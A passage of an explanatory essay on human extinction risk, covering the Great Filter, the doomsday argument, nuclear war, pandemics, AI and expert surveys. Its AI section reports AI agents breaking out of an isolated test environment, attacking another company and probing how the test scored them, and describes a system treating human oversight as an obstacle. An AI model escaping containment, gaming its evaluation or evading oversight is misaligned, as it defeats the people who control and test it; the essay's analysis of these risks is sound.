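Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser as a civilization, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity, even if individuals change little. Thorstad finds this short on detail. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a united humanity would include at most twenty times as many people as any of these countries. He thinks this could make reducing the risk at most twenty times as important to those in charge, which is far less than the argument needs. But his calculation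 covers only how much governments would care about the risk. Unity would also remove the rivalry behind a safe first strike, and the calculation doesn't measure how much risk that would eliminate.

**Wealth and defensive technology.** In a model by the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner, consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose, so it makes sense to move workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, the best allocation reduces the risk fast enough to give humanity a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that the dangers that most worry people come more from technology than from consumption. He adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a device that deflects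 asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. He also argues that societies rarely allocate resources in the best way, because each country would prefer others to pay for global safety. A commenter on his forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspects that the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially and fast. If so, the model gives little reason to expect such progress, because it assumes it from the start.

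**Settling space.** Sagan thought that every surviving civilization would have to become spacefaring. If people lived on five planets, each with an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be only 0.03%. But if a single cause could reach them all, the risk would still be 20%. Settlement helps most with natural hazards, such as asteroids. Ord puts the existential risk from natural hazards at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad doubts that a pathogen or a hostile artificial intelligence able to kill everyone on Earth would fail to reach a colony on Mars. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they are widely dispersed. Some settlements might isolate themselves deliberately, and even a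 minority of survivors could have a long future. Thorstad also worries that self-sufficient settlements may take many centuries to build, and Rendall's reply addresses this less well. The settlements might also be dangerous. According to The Space Review, Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts human expansion into space in the same category as nuclear war.

Thorstad's criticisms weaken the case for expecting risk to fall, but even an unlikely fall can add much to the value of prevention. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk will drop to 0.1% a century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. On average, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, seventeen times its value if the danger is certainly permanent. The value would be astronomical only if the later risk were much lower or the future became far more valuable over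 time.

Thorstad also leaves out the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage every other risk. He says this raises too many questions for a single paper. Ord and many others who think the current risk is high attribute much of it to artificial intelligence whose goals conflict with ours.

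## Inferences from cosmic silence, birth order and evolution

Some arguments for expecting early human extinction don't depend on any particular weapon. One starts from the fact that astronomers see no other civilizations, another from the number of people born so far, and a third from the fact that the longest-lived forms of life aren't intelligent. If any of them were sound, there would be reason to expect extinction even if Sotos's estimates of dangerous actors were far too high.

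### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly across the universe. The first seven are the right kind of star system, self-replicating molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at step eight, and step nine is an explosion of colonization. None of the roughly billion trillion stars in the visible universe shows any sign of step nine. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson calls this barrier the Great Filter. The easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more of the filter must lie ahead.

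This reasoning assumes that advanced civilizations would be visible. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) estimates that self-copying probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. Many civilizations might prefer to stay at home, but one that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy. Hanson adds that competition favours whoever expands, so explanations based on peaceful or contented aliens work only if nearly all of them behave alike.

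Bostrom argues that a filter in our future would have to stop almost every civilization at our stage, because if even a few in a thousand got through, one of them would probably have arrived by now. That rules out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which some civilizations would escape by luck. It also rules out the fall of empires, since a delay of a thousand years hardly matters when some planets are billions of years older than Earth. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually all advanced civilizations discover and that almost always destroys them. Sotos offers his model as an explanation of this kind.

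For this reason Bostrom hopes that probes find no life on Mars. If life had begun independently on two planets in one solar system, it would probably be common in the galaxy, and its origin could not be the main barrier. Fossils of complex animals would be worse news than bacteria because they would rule out more of the past steps as the main barrier.

But a filter ahead need not mean extinction. Hanson notes that if fast travel between the stars is impossible, humanity would have good chances of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system. A permanent ban on colonization would also leave the sky empty. Nor can we infer from the silence when a filter would operate, since one that operates at any time in the next million years would explain it as well as one that operates this century.

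Hanson thinks most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. A common objection is that life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet cooled, so its origin can't have been very hard. He answers with a model of someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The two hardest would normally take 10 hours and 100 hours, but in the rare cases where all five open in time, each takes about 14 minutes on average. Similarly, observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded in time, so the speed of a step on Earth is weak evidence of how hard it was.

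Even if most of the filter is in the past, we could still be in great danger. Hanson calculates that eleven steps, each with an average chance of about one in a hundred, could account for the whole filter. Ten would be behind us. The eleventh would be avoiding both self-destruction and a permanent ban on colonization, and humanity would have only a 1% chance of managing it. He doesn't claim that the difficulty is spread evenly, and we can't tell from the silence how much of it belongs to the last step.

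### Whether the silence needs explaining

The case for a filter ahead is strongest if we would otherwise expect the galaxy to be full of civilizations. That expectation usually comes from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors. These factors include the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most users enter a single best guess for each factor.

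*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a simplified example to show why this is a mistake. Suppose the chance of intelligent life at a given star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. But repeatedly drawing all nine factors at random from that range gives an empty galaxy about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny. Using only the best guesses is the same error as putting the average annual risk of extinction into the survival formula when the true risk may be very low.

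For their main estimate, they use ranges meant to reflect current scientific knowledge. The widest is for the rate at which life originates, which they give a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean number of civilizations in the galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before accounting for the lack of any observed sign of other civilizations, the estimate gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for that silence raises the chances to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on what one thinks astronomers would have noticed.

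Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is "only very weak evidence" about whether we will soon go extinct. Observing silence lowers the estimates of all the uncertain factors, but the most uncertain ones fall by far the furthest. The median for the fraction of planets with life falls by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, while the median lifetime of a civilization falls by roughly half at most.

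The ranges are partly their own judgement, so they also ran the calculation with figures taken at random from other researchers' published estimates. That gave a 30% chance of an empty galaxy, lower but still high enough to make the silence unsurprising. Their conclusion about extinction would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven orders of magnitude. Independent life on Mars would therefore still be bad news, though less decisive than Bostrom suggests, because the later steps from simple cells to intelligence might be hard enough to explain the silence on their own.

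In *A Statistical Estimation of the Occurrence of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) simulated the Milky Way and found that the probability of self-annihilation affected the number and age of civilizations more than the rate at which life begins or the time it takes to evolve. This shows how much the number would change if the probability were different. It isn't evidence that self-annihilation is likely, because they had no observations of civilizations from which to measure the probability.

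### The doomsday argument

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed an argument that starts from each person's place in the order of all human births, past and future, and uses no astronomy.

Your place in the order of human births is r, and the total number of people who will ever live is N. If you have no reason to think you come especially early or late, you can treat yourself as a random draw from all N people. The fraction r/N is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a 50% chance that it is more than one half, which would mean N is less than 2r, and a 95% chance that it is more than one twentieth, which would mean N is less than 20r.

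If 100 billion people have been born so far, there is a 50% chance that fewer than 100 billion are still to come, and a 95% chance that fewer than 1.9 trillion are. At 130 million births a year, it would take about 770 years to reach the first number and about 15,000 years to reach the second.

The best-known count of past births, from the Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, is somewhat higher at 117 billion, which moves the bounds to about 900 and 17,100 years. The bureau's demographers Kaneda and Haub (2021) expected another 4 billion births by 2050, or about 138 million a year, so 130 million is a reasonable round figure. The count of past births is less certain because there are no demographic data for more than 99% of human history. A writer in Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* thinks 117 billion is far too small.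 Doubling the count would double both bounds.

The argument limits the number of births, so the limit in years depends on the birth rate. If the population shrank until only 13 million people were born each year, the 50% bound would move from 900 years to 9,000. The argument also gives less support to a forecast of extinction within centuries than its name suggests. With 117 billion past births and a steady 130 million a year, it implies about a 36% chance that the last birth comes within 500 years.

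Leslie's version starts from our existing beliefs about the dangers. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that humanity will end after 200 billion births and a 90% chance that it will last for 20 trillion. Being roughly the 117 billionth person is a hundred times more likely if the total is 200 billion, just as drawing a particular numbered ticket is more likely from a small box than from a large one. Taking your birth rank into account raises the probability of the early end from 10% to about 92%.

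Leslie's own estimate was much milder: in *The End of the World* he put the risk of extinction over the next five centuries at about 30%. If the annual risk were constant, it would be about 0.07%, and the median survival time would be about 970 years. His figure is close to the 36% above, but it is a personal judgement that also draws on his survey of particular threats.

### Years, births and the choice of reference class

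The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a very different result from similar reasoning, because he counted years. If we are living at a random moment in humanity's history, there is a 95% chance that we are in its middle 95%, in which case humanity's future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. According to PBS's *J. Richard Gott III*, he took the past as 200,000 years, which gives a future of between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. His original paper, *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), gave humanity's total lifespan as 0.2 to 8 million years.

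If we sample years instead of births, the chance that humanity ends within 500 years is only about 0.25%, compared with 36%. The numbers differ because most of history had few people in it, so a random year probably falls when the population was small, while a random birth probably falls when it was large. Counting births seems more natural, since only people can wonder when humanity will end. But the large gap shows that the forecast depends mostly on the choice of what to sample.

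In *Space Longevity*, Gott reports testing his rule on 313 world leaders who were in power on the day his paper appeared. The rule had succeeded in 94.55% of cases, with one still undecided. The physicist Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts that the method has "a grain of truth" but denies that it can predict everything Gott applies it to. The rule gives a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living another 90 years, and anyone who knows how long people live can make a better prediction. A high success rate across hundreds of leaders doesn't make the rule the best guide to any one of them. Humanity is also a single case, and we know much more about it than its age.

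Anyone who counts births has to decide whose births to count, which is known as the reference class problem. If Neanderthals are included, r goes up and the bounds move further away. If only people who could have heard of the argument are included, the count starts in the 1980s and has reached about six billion births, which puts the 50% bound less than 50 years ahead. If only biological humans are included, the class could end because our descendants had become something else, without anyone dying early. Defenders can reply that some way of reasoning about our own position must be right, and that if every person who ever lives uses the 95% rule, about 95% of them will be correct. But the 95% result holds for any class, so it is no reason to choose one over another.

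Another objection, the self-indication reply, is that your existence is evidence that many people exist, because a world with more people has more chances to contain you. In the example with two possible totals, the world of 20 trillion people therefore gets a hundred times the weight of the smaller one. This exactly cancels the hundredfold update from your birth order, so the probability of an early end returns to 10%. The drawback is that the same rule would make us almost certain, without any astronomical evidence, that the universe contains enormous numbers of observers.

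Self-indication may also revive the concern that the Great Filter lies ahead of us. *SIA doomsday*, a post on LessWrong, applies self-indication to planets instead of people. It considers three equally likely worlds, each with three planets where life can pass through an early stage, a middle stage like ours and a late stage. The worlds differ in where a filter stops life on all but one planet. If the filter comes before the early or the middle stage, one planet reaches our stage. If it comes after the middle stage, all three do. Because we are at the middle stage, self-indication gives the late filter three times the weight of either alternative, raising its probability from one third to 60%. With millions of planets, a late filter would be close to certain.

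Sandberg and colleagues' main calculation gives no such extra weight to worlds with many observers, so someone who accepts self-indication can't simply rely on their result. Accepting self-indication avoids the argument from birth order but makes the filter a more serious concern, while rejecting it leaves the birth-order argument standing and makes the filter less of a concern. As Hanson remarks, the statistical arguments of Gott and Leslie depend heavily on what else one assumes, and there is no agreement about which of these rules is correct.

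### An argument from evolution

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, argues from the history of life that general intelligence may be a poor way for a species to survive. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion, compared with about 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*. In the mass extinction 66 million years ago, the surviving animals tended to be small, eat many kinds of food and shelter in burrows or water. Palaeontologists don't credit brain size for their survival.

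Klotz's central claim, which he calls the existential risk paradox, is that general intelligence appears to be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. The ability to understand and manipulate nature produced both nuclear physics and nuclear weapons. People needed about 290,000 years to develop agriculture but only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz infers that this danger may be a predictable result of intelligence. He adds that even an artificial general intelligence that shared human values might inherit it.

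The only evidence for this is one species, which hasn't died out. A single case can show that intelligence is able to produce such dangers, but not how often they are fatal. Klotz suggests that the Great Filter may lie ahead of us, which would add other civilizations to the sample, but he calls this speculative, and the silence is equally consistent with there being no other civilizations.

Klotz's comparisons also favour unintelligent lineages, because he picked ones that are still alive, and countless others without general intelligence have disappeared. He concedes this survivorship bias, but replies that some unintelligent lineages have lasted extraordinarily long and no intelligent one has yet done so. That is true, but no intelligent lineage has had time to last that long. He also compares one species with whole groups of species. Mammals as a group have existed for around 200 million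 years, while a mammal species lasts about two million on average, according to Gott, and the Neanderthals lasted about 300,000. Compared with other mammal species, *Homo sapiens* is young but not unusual.

Mass extinctions are an even weaker test. The one 66 million years ago eliminated about 76% of all species, and neither those species nor the survivors had general intelligence. Comparing the two groups can show whether slightly larger brains helped, but not whether a species that could see the asteroid coming would have done better.

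Intelligence is the only known trait that could prevent an asteroid impact. *The Case for Technosignatures* (Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues, 2022) describes humanity as the first species on Earth able to prevent its own extinction, for instance by diverting asteroids, controlling pandemics or building refuges in space. Klotz calls this the most compelling objection to his view. He answers that no intelligent species has yet saved itself from extinction this way, and that intelligent species seem to create dangers faster than they learn to control them.

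Ord's estimates support him for the present century, since they attribute almost none of the existential risk to natural hazards, but the balance could change over longer periods. At Ord's rate for natural hazards, one in 10,000 per century, a species that could do nothing about them would have a median survival time of about 700,000 years. A species that got through a short dangerous period and then learned to prevent natural disasters could last far longer. Whether intelligence shortens or lengthens a species' life therefore depends on whether the dangers it creates are permanent, and we can't tell that from the fossil record.

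Klotz denies arguing that humanity is doomed, and calls his evidence suggestive, not conclusive. He thinks even another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence that intelligence helps a species last.

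## What evidence there is that technology could kill everyone

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk of extinction from natural causes could plausibly be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimate that limit from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, assuming the annual risk was constant. If the risk had been one in 14,000 a year, humanity's chance of surviving that long would have been about one in a million, so they conclude that the real risk is almost guaranteed to be lower. At one in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been one in ten, so they conclude only that the real risk is likely to be below that level.

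A longer survival record gives a lower upper limit on the risk. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and applying the one-in-ten test to that period gives a limit of one in 870,000 a year, or roughly one in 8,700 a century. This is close to Ord's estimate of one in 10,000 a century for natural hazards, though the two figures aren't independent, since Ord worked on both. The method doesn't depend on a list of hazards, so it covers undiscovered ones as well as asteroids and volcanoes.

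Survivorship bias could make this ceiling too low, but in the simplest model, correcting for it raises the ceiling by less than a factor of two. The bias arises because only a species that has lasted long enough to develop science can work out its own age, so every such species might find a long past, however dangerous its world. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that in a very dangerous world, most species that developed science would have done so quickly. If the annual risk were one in 1,000 and science normally took a million years to appear, the few species that developed it would typically have done so in about 1,000 years, and so would find a short past. The bias would be severe only if science needed a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible because chance plays some part in virtually all biological and cultural change.

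The ceiling doesn't apply to dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and surviving that long rules out very little. An annual extinction risk of 2% would have given humanity about a one in five chance of surviving from 1945 to 2026, so the record is compatible with that rate, even though the median survival time would be only 34 years.

Technology can also make old dangers worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that a naturally emerging disease could now spread further than before. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the research, cites a similar caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the ceiling on natural extinction risk does not account for how ancient hazards might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization.

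Cosmic rays provide something like a natural test of Bostrom's strangelet case, since they often collide at much higher energies than particle accelerators produce and have not destroyed the Earth. No such test exists for nuclear arsenals, engineered organisms or artificial intelligence, so the evidence has to come from working out how each could kill people and who would be left.

### Nuclear war

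Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would still leave about eight million. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, an extinction-level catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments where humans live and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. People would also have to be unable to understand the threat and respond to it adequately.

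The worst estimates for nuclear war come from models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities dims the sun for years and causes harvests to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects. Even the highest of these estimates leaves around three billion people alive.

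Everyone would die only if conditions were so much worse than in these models that no community anywhere could feed itself until the sunlight returned. A few thousand people who could fish or farm far from the fighting would be enough to prevent extinction, at least for a time, even without cities, states or industry. Nuclear arsenals have also shrunk, from a peak of over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023.

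ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to deal with other threats. He gives the example of a planet too damaged by war to divert an asteroid. That combination is very improbable, because a large asteroid would have to arrive during the recovery. A second disaster caused by people seems more likely, especially if the war had destroyed the institutions that would normally prevent it. Even so, he thinks it would be very hard for several threats combined to cause total extinction.

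### Engineered pandemics

The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases European colonists brought to the Americas killed 90% of the indigenous population, but there were survivors, and they have many descendants today. Among other species, infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008.

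A natural disease could cause human extinction only if it reached nearly all humans and killed or sterilized almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for this to happen, though he thinks a pandemic could contribute to extinction alongside other causes.

People might use biotechnology to create a disease more dangerous than any in nature. To kill everyone, it would still have to reach isolated communities and defeat every attempt at protection, and published scenarios often stop short of that. Gopal and colleagues, for instance, describe two ways a pandemic could bring down civilization, most probably after the accidental or deliberate release of a modified organism. Showing that extinction would follow such a collapse would require a further argument.

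Some people want to cause mass death. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to wipe out humanity except for several thousand of its own members. It tried to develop a biological weapon and carried out local attacks with a nerve agent. The case is evidence that the apocalyptic residual exists, and that people who want such an outcome can lack the means to achieve it.

In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research towards one kind of synthetic bacterium, which doesn't exist yet. They argued that it would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. If they are right, the usual assumption that a human pandemic would spare distantly related species would fail, and survivors might also lose much of their food. This prediction comes from biological theory and would be dangerous to test, so its probability is hard to estimate.

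The numerical estimates differ widely. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged extinction from an engineered organism extremely unlikely but didn't rule it out. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over the next century, which Thorstad has criticized as too high. ÓhÉigeartaigh doubts that the probability can be estimated robustly.

### Artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence could make other dangers worse, for example by making wars more destructive or advancing biology faster than governments can regulate it. In those cases weapons or pathogens would still do the killing, and the same limits would apply. ÓhÉigeartaigh links extinction most directly to loss of control over a system that plans better than any human. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle, or alter the Earth's environment for its own purposes regardless of whether people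 could live in it. Unlike a pathogen or a nuclear winter, it could also keep acting against survivors after the first disaster.

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, described the work in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and the three put their scepticism aside and tried to set out in detail how it might happen. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, not the collapse of society. They examined whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, but left out whether it would try.

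The RAND team examined how an AI might exploit nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, the last through malicious geoengineering, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They concluded that causing extinction would be very hard but not impossible. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, they found that nuclear war and climate change are unlikely routes and pandemics are a bigger threat. AI could still cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

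RAND's conclusion is strongest for the three dangers it examined. Anyone who claims that an AI would kill everybody by starting a nuclear war now has to explain what would happen to the survivors. But three researchers can't assess a method that nobody has thought of, and a system more intelligent than humans might find one. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that besides viruses and cyberattacks there were "countless other ways it could get rid of us if it wanted to", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He may be right, and that possibility is a reason for caution, but it isn't a basis for estimating a probability.

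The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* criticizes RAND for remaining sceptical when many top AI researchers warn of this outcome, and for discouraging a precautionary pause in AI development. How much the researchers' warnings should count depends on the reasoning behind them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains what an argument that AI could cause human extinction would need to contain. In a typical case, an AI system malfunctions or someone misuses it. The effects must then reach the real world, spread widely and defeat every attempt to stop them. This causes a civilization-scale catastrophe, which leads to extinction only if all the survivors die too. Each step needs its own evidence. For instance, an excellent score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a system could act effectively in the world or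 that people would be unable to stop it. None of the steps requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

They also separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that humanity fails to recover:

p × (1 − Q)

In this formula, p is the probability that AI causes a civilization-scale catastrophe. Q is the probability that, after such a catastrophe, humanity avoids extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment, meaning the lasting loss of any real influence over its own future. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe leading to one of these outcomes is p × (1 − Q). The formula comes without estimates of p or Q, but it shows how people who agree about the risk of catastrophe can disagree about the risk of these outcomes. If p is 20%, the result is 10% when Q is 50%, but only 0.2% when Q is 99%. The formula leaves out gradual disempowerment, in which people hand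 over one decision after another and lose the means to take them back. That could happen while everyone remained alive and prosperous, so evidence for it isn't evidence for extinction.

The best recent evidence concerns the early steps. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scoring them. These findings make it much harder to argue that AI systems will stay where their developers put them, but they provide very little evidence about whether such systems could kill a large number of people, let alone everyone.

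Some sceptics question whether a system capable of such things will exist soon. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) grants that current systems can improve parts of their own machinery, but notes that they pursue goals people have set. He says no system has been shown to keep improving itself without human help, and he expects humans to supply the major new ideas for the foreseeable future. If he is right, loss of control to a superhuman system is further off. His argument is weaker as a reason to doubt the danger from misuse, or from a more limited system with access to something critical. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can lack adequate control over a machine even if it doesn't surpass humans at everything.

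### Surveys and forecasts

Technology has never caused human extinction, so most published probabilities are personal judgements. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophes put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19% and attributed most of that to technologies still in development. Ord's similar figure of one in six for the next century covers existential catastrophes in general, not only extinction.

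In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought specialists together with superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. The specialists' estimates of existential risk were roughly ten times higher than the superforecasters', according to Kauk (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from a group called AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 edition, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues took part. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered that version, the median was 5% and the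 mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

AI Impacts collected answers for the next edition in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results. The organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of them. On the same question, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

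The doubling of the median probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small group changes its answer. In the 2023 survey, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers had already put the chance at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. The mean rose by only about two percentage points.

Other recent surveys ask about disasters much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts who took part in three rounds of questions in late 2025. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths (a million is about one in 8,000 people alive) or more than $100 billion in losses. In spring 2026 the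 Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr.

Public opinion polls are harder to turn into probabilities. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that in an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity. "Somewhat likely" may mean 60% to one person and 5% to another. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development, but a person could favour that without expecting extinction.

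Individual researchers have given more alarming figures. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10% is about 1% a year, roughly 150 times the highest yearly risk from natural causes that is consistent with how long humanity has survived. Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't a representative sample.

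### Why the numbers differ

Several of these figures are close to 10%, but they answer different questions:

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in global catastrophes | 2008 | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 19% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None | Median 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None | Median 10% |
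| 272 AI experts | Late 2025 | For example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Extinction from AI | Ten years | Over 10% |

A researcher who answered 10% in the AI Impacts survey might have meant 1% for extinction and 9% for a future in which humans survive but have no power, but the answer doesn't show that split. Reports about the survey often leave out this distinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 that reported the 5% median as a 5% chance that AI "could wipe out humanity".

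The question also has no deadline, so an answer could cover the next ten years or the next thousand. Hubinger's figure is therefore a much stronger claim than the researchers' median, although both are around 10%.

Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change researchers' estimates. In the 2024 survey, researchers also estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The organizers aren't sure why the gap is so large. If wording can shift researchers' answers about their own field by 56 years, their estimates of an unprecedented catastrophe may be just as unstable.

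The results also depend on who responded. Only about a tenth of the invited researchers replied in 2024, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to reply. The organizers think the survey probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. The results were more than 18 months old when they came out, so they predate the events of 2026.

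No forecaster has a track record on human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or years, and that skill may not carry over to extinction. Surviving another decade would also be only weak evidence about which forecasts are right. Suppose someone considers two estimates equally credible, a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 1% chance. If humanity survives those ten years, they should favour the lower estimate by only about 52% to 48%.

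More discussion may not bring the estimates closer. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) mention an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months and produced little agreement. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic ones and 16 neutral ones. Opposing speakers disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of AI, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A dispute about recovery is largely a dispute about Q in Sienicki and Sienicki's formula, and Q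 is the part with the least available evidence.

### Asking language models

In November 2026 Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers, repeating every query five times. Each model gave a probability, a range, a main cause and a short explanation. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The human answers varied five times as much. The models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause 88% of the time.

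Kauk thinks it unlikely that the models reached such similar answers independently. Language models learn from human writing, which may include the survey question and published answers to it, and developers then adjust how the models respond. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and other explanations may have drawn on the same material without mentioning it. If all 241 models learned from much the same text, their agreement adds little to what that text already contained. The study is good evidence of how current models answer this question, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is.

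The typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so their higher estimates may reflect a better assessment of what AI can do, but they could also reflect different training data. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the range. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers follow a model's measured abilities, and whether they stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of its training data.

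## Lowering the risk by limiting technology or reducing population

People can try to lower the risk of extinction without knowing how large it is. In Sotos's model, they could do this by reducing either the number of actors able to end civilization (E) or the chance that each of them does so in a given year (P). Limits on technology lower E, and better motives lower P. A smaller population might also lower E, but only if the number of dangerous actors depends on population size.

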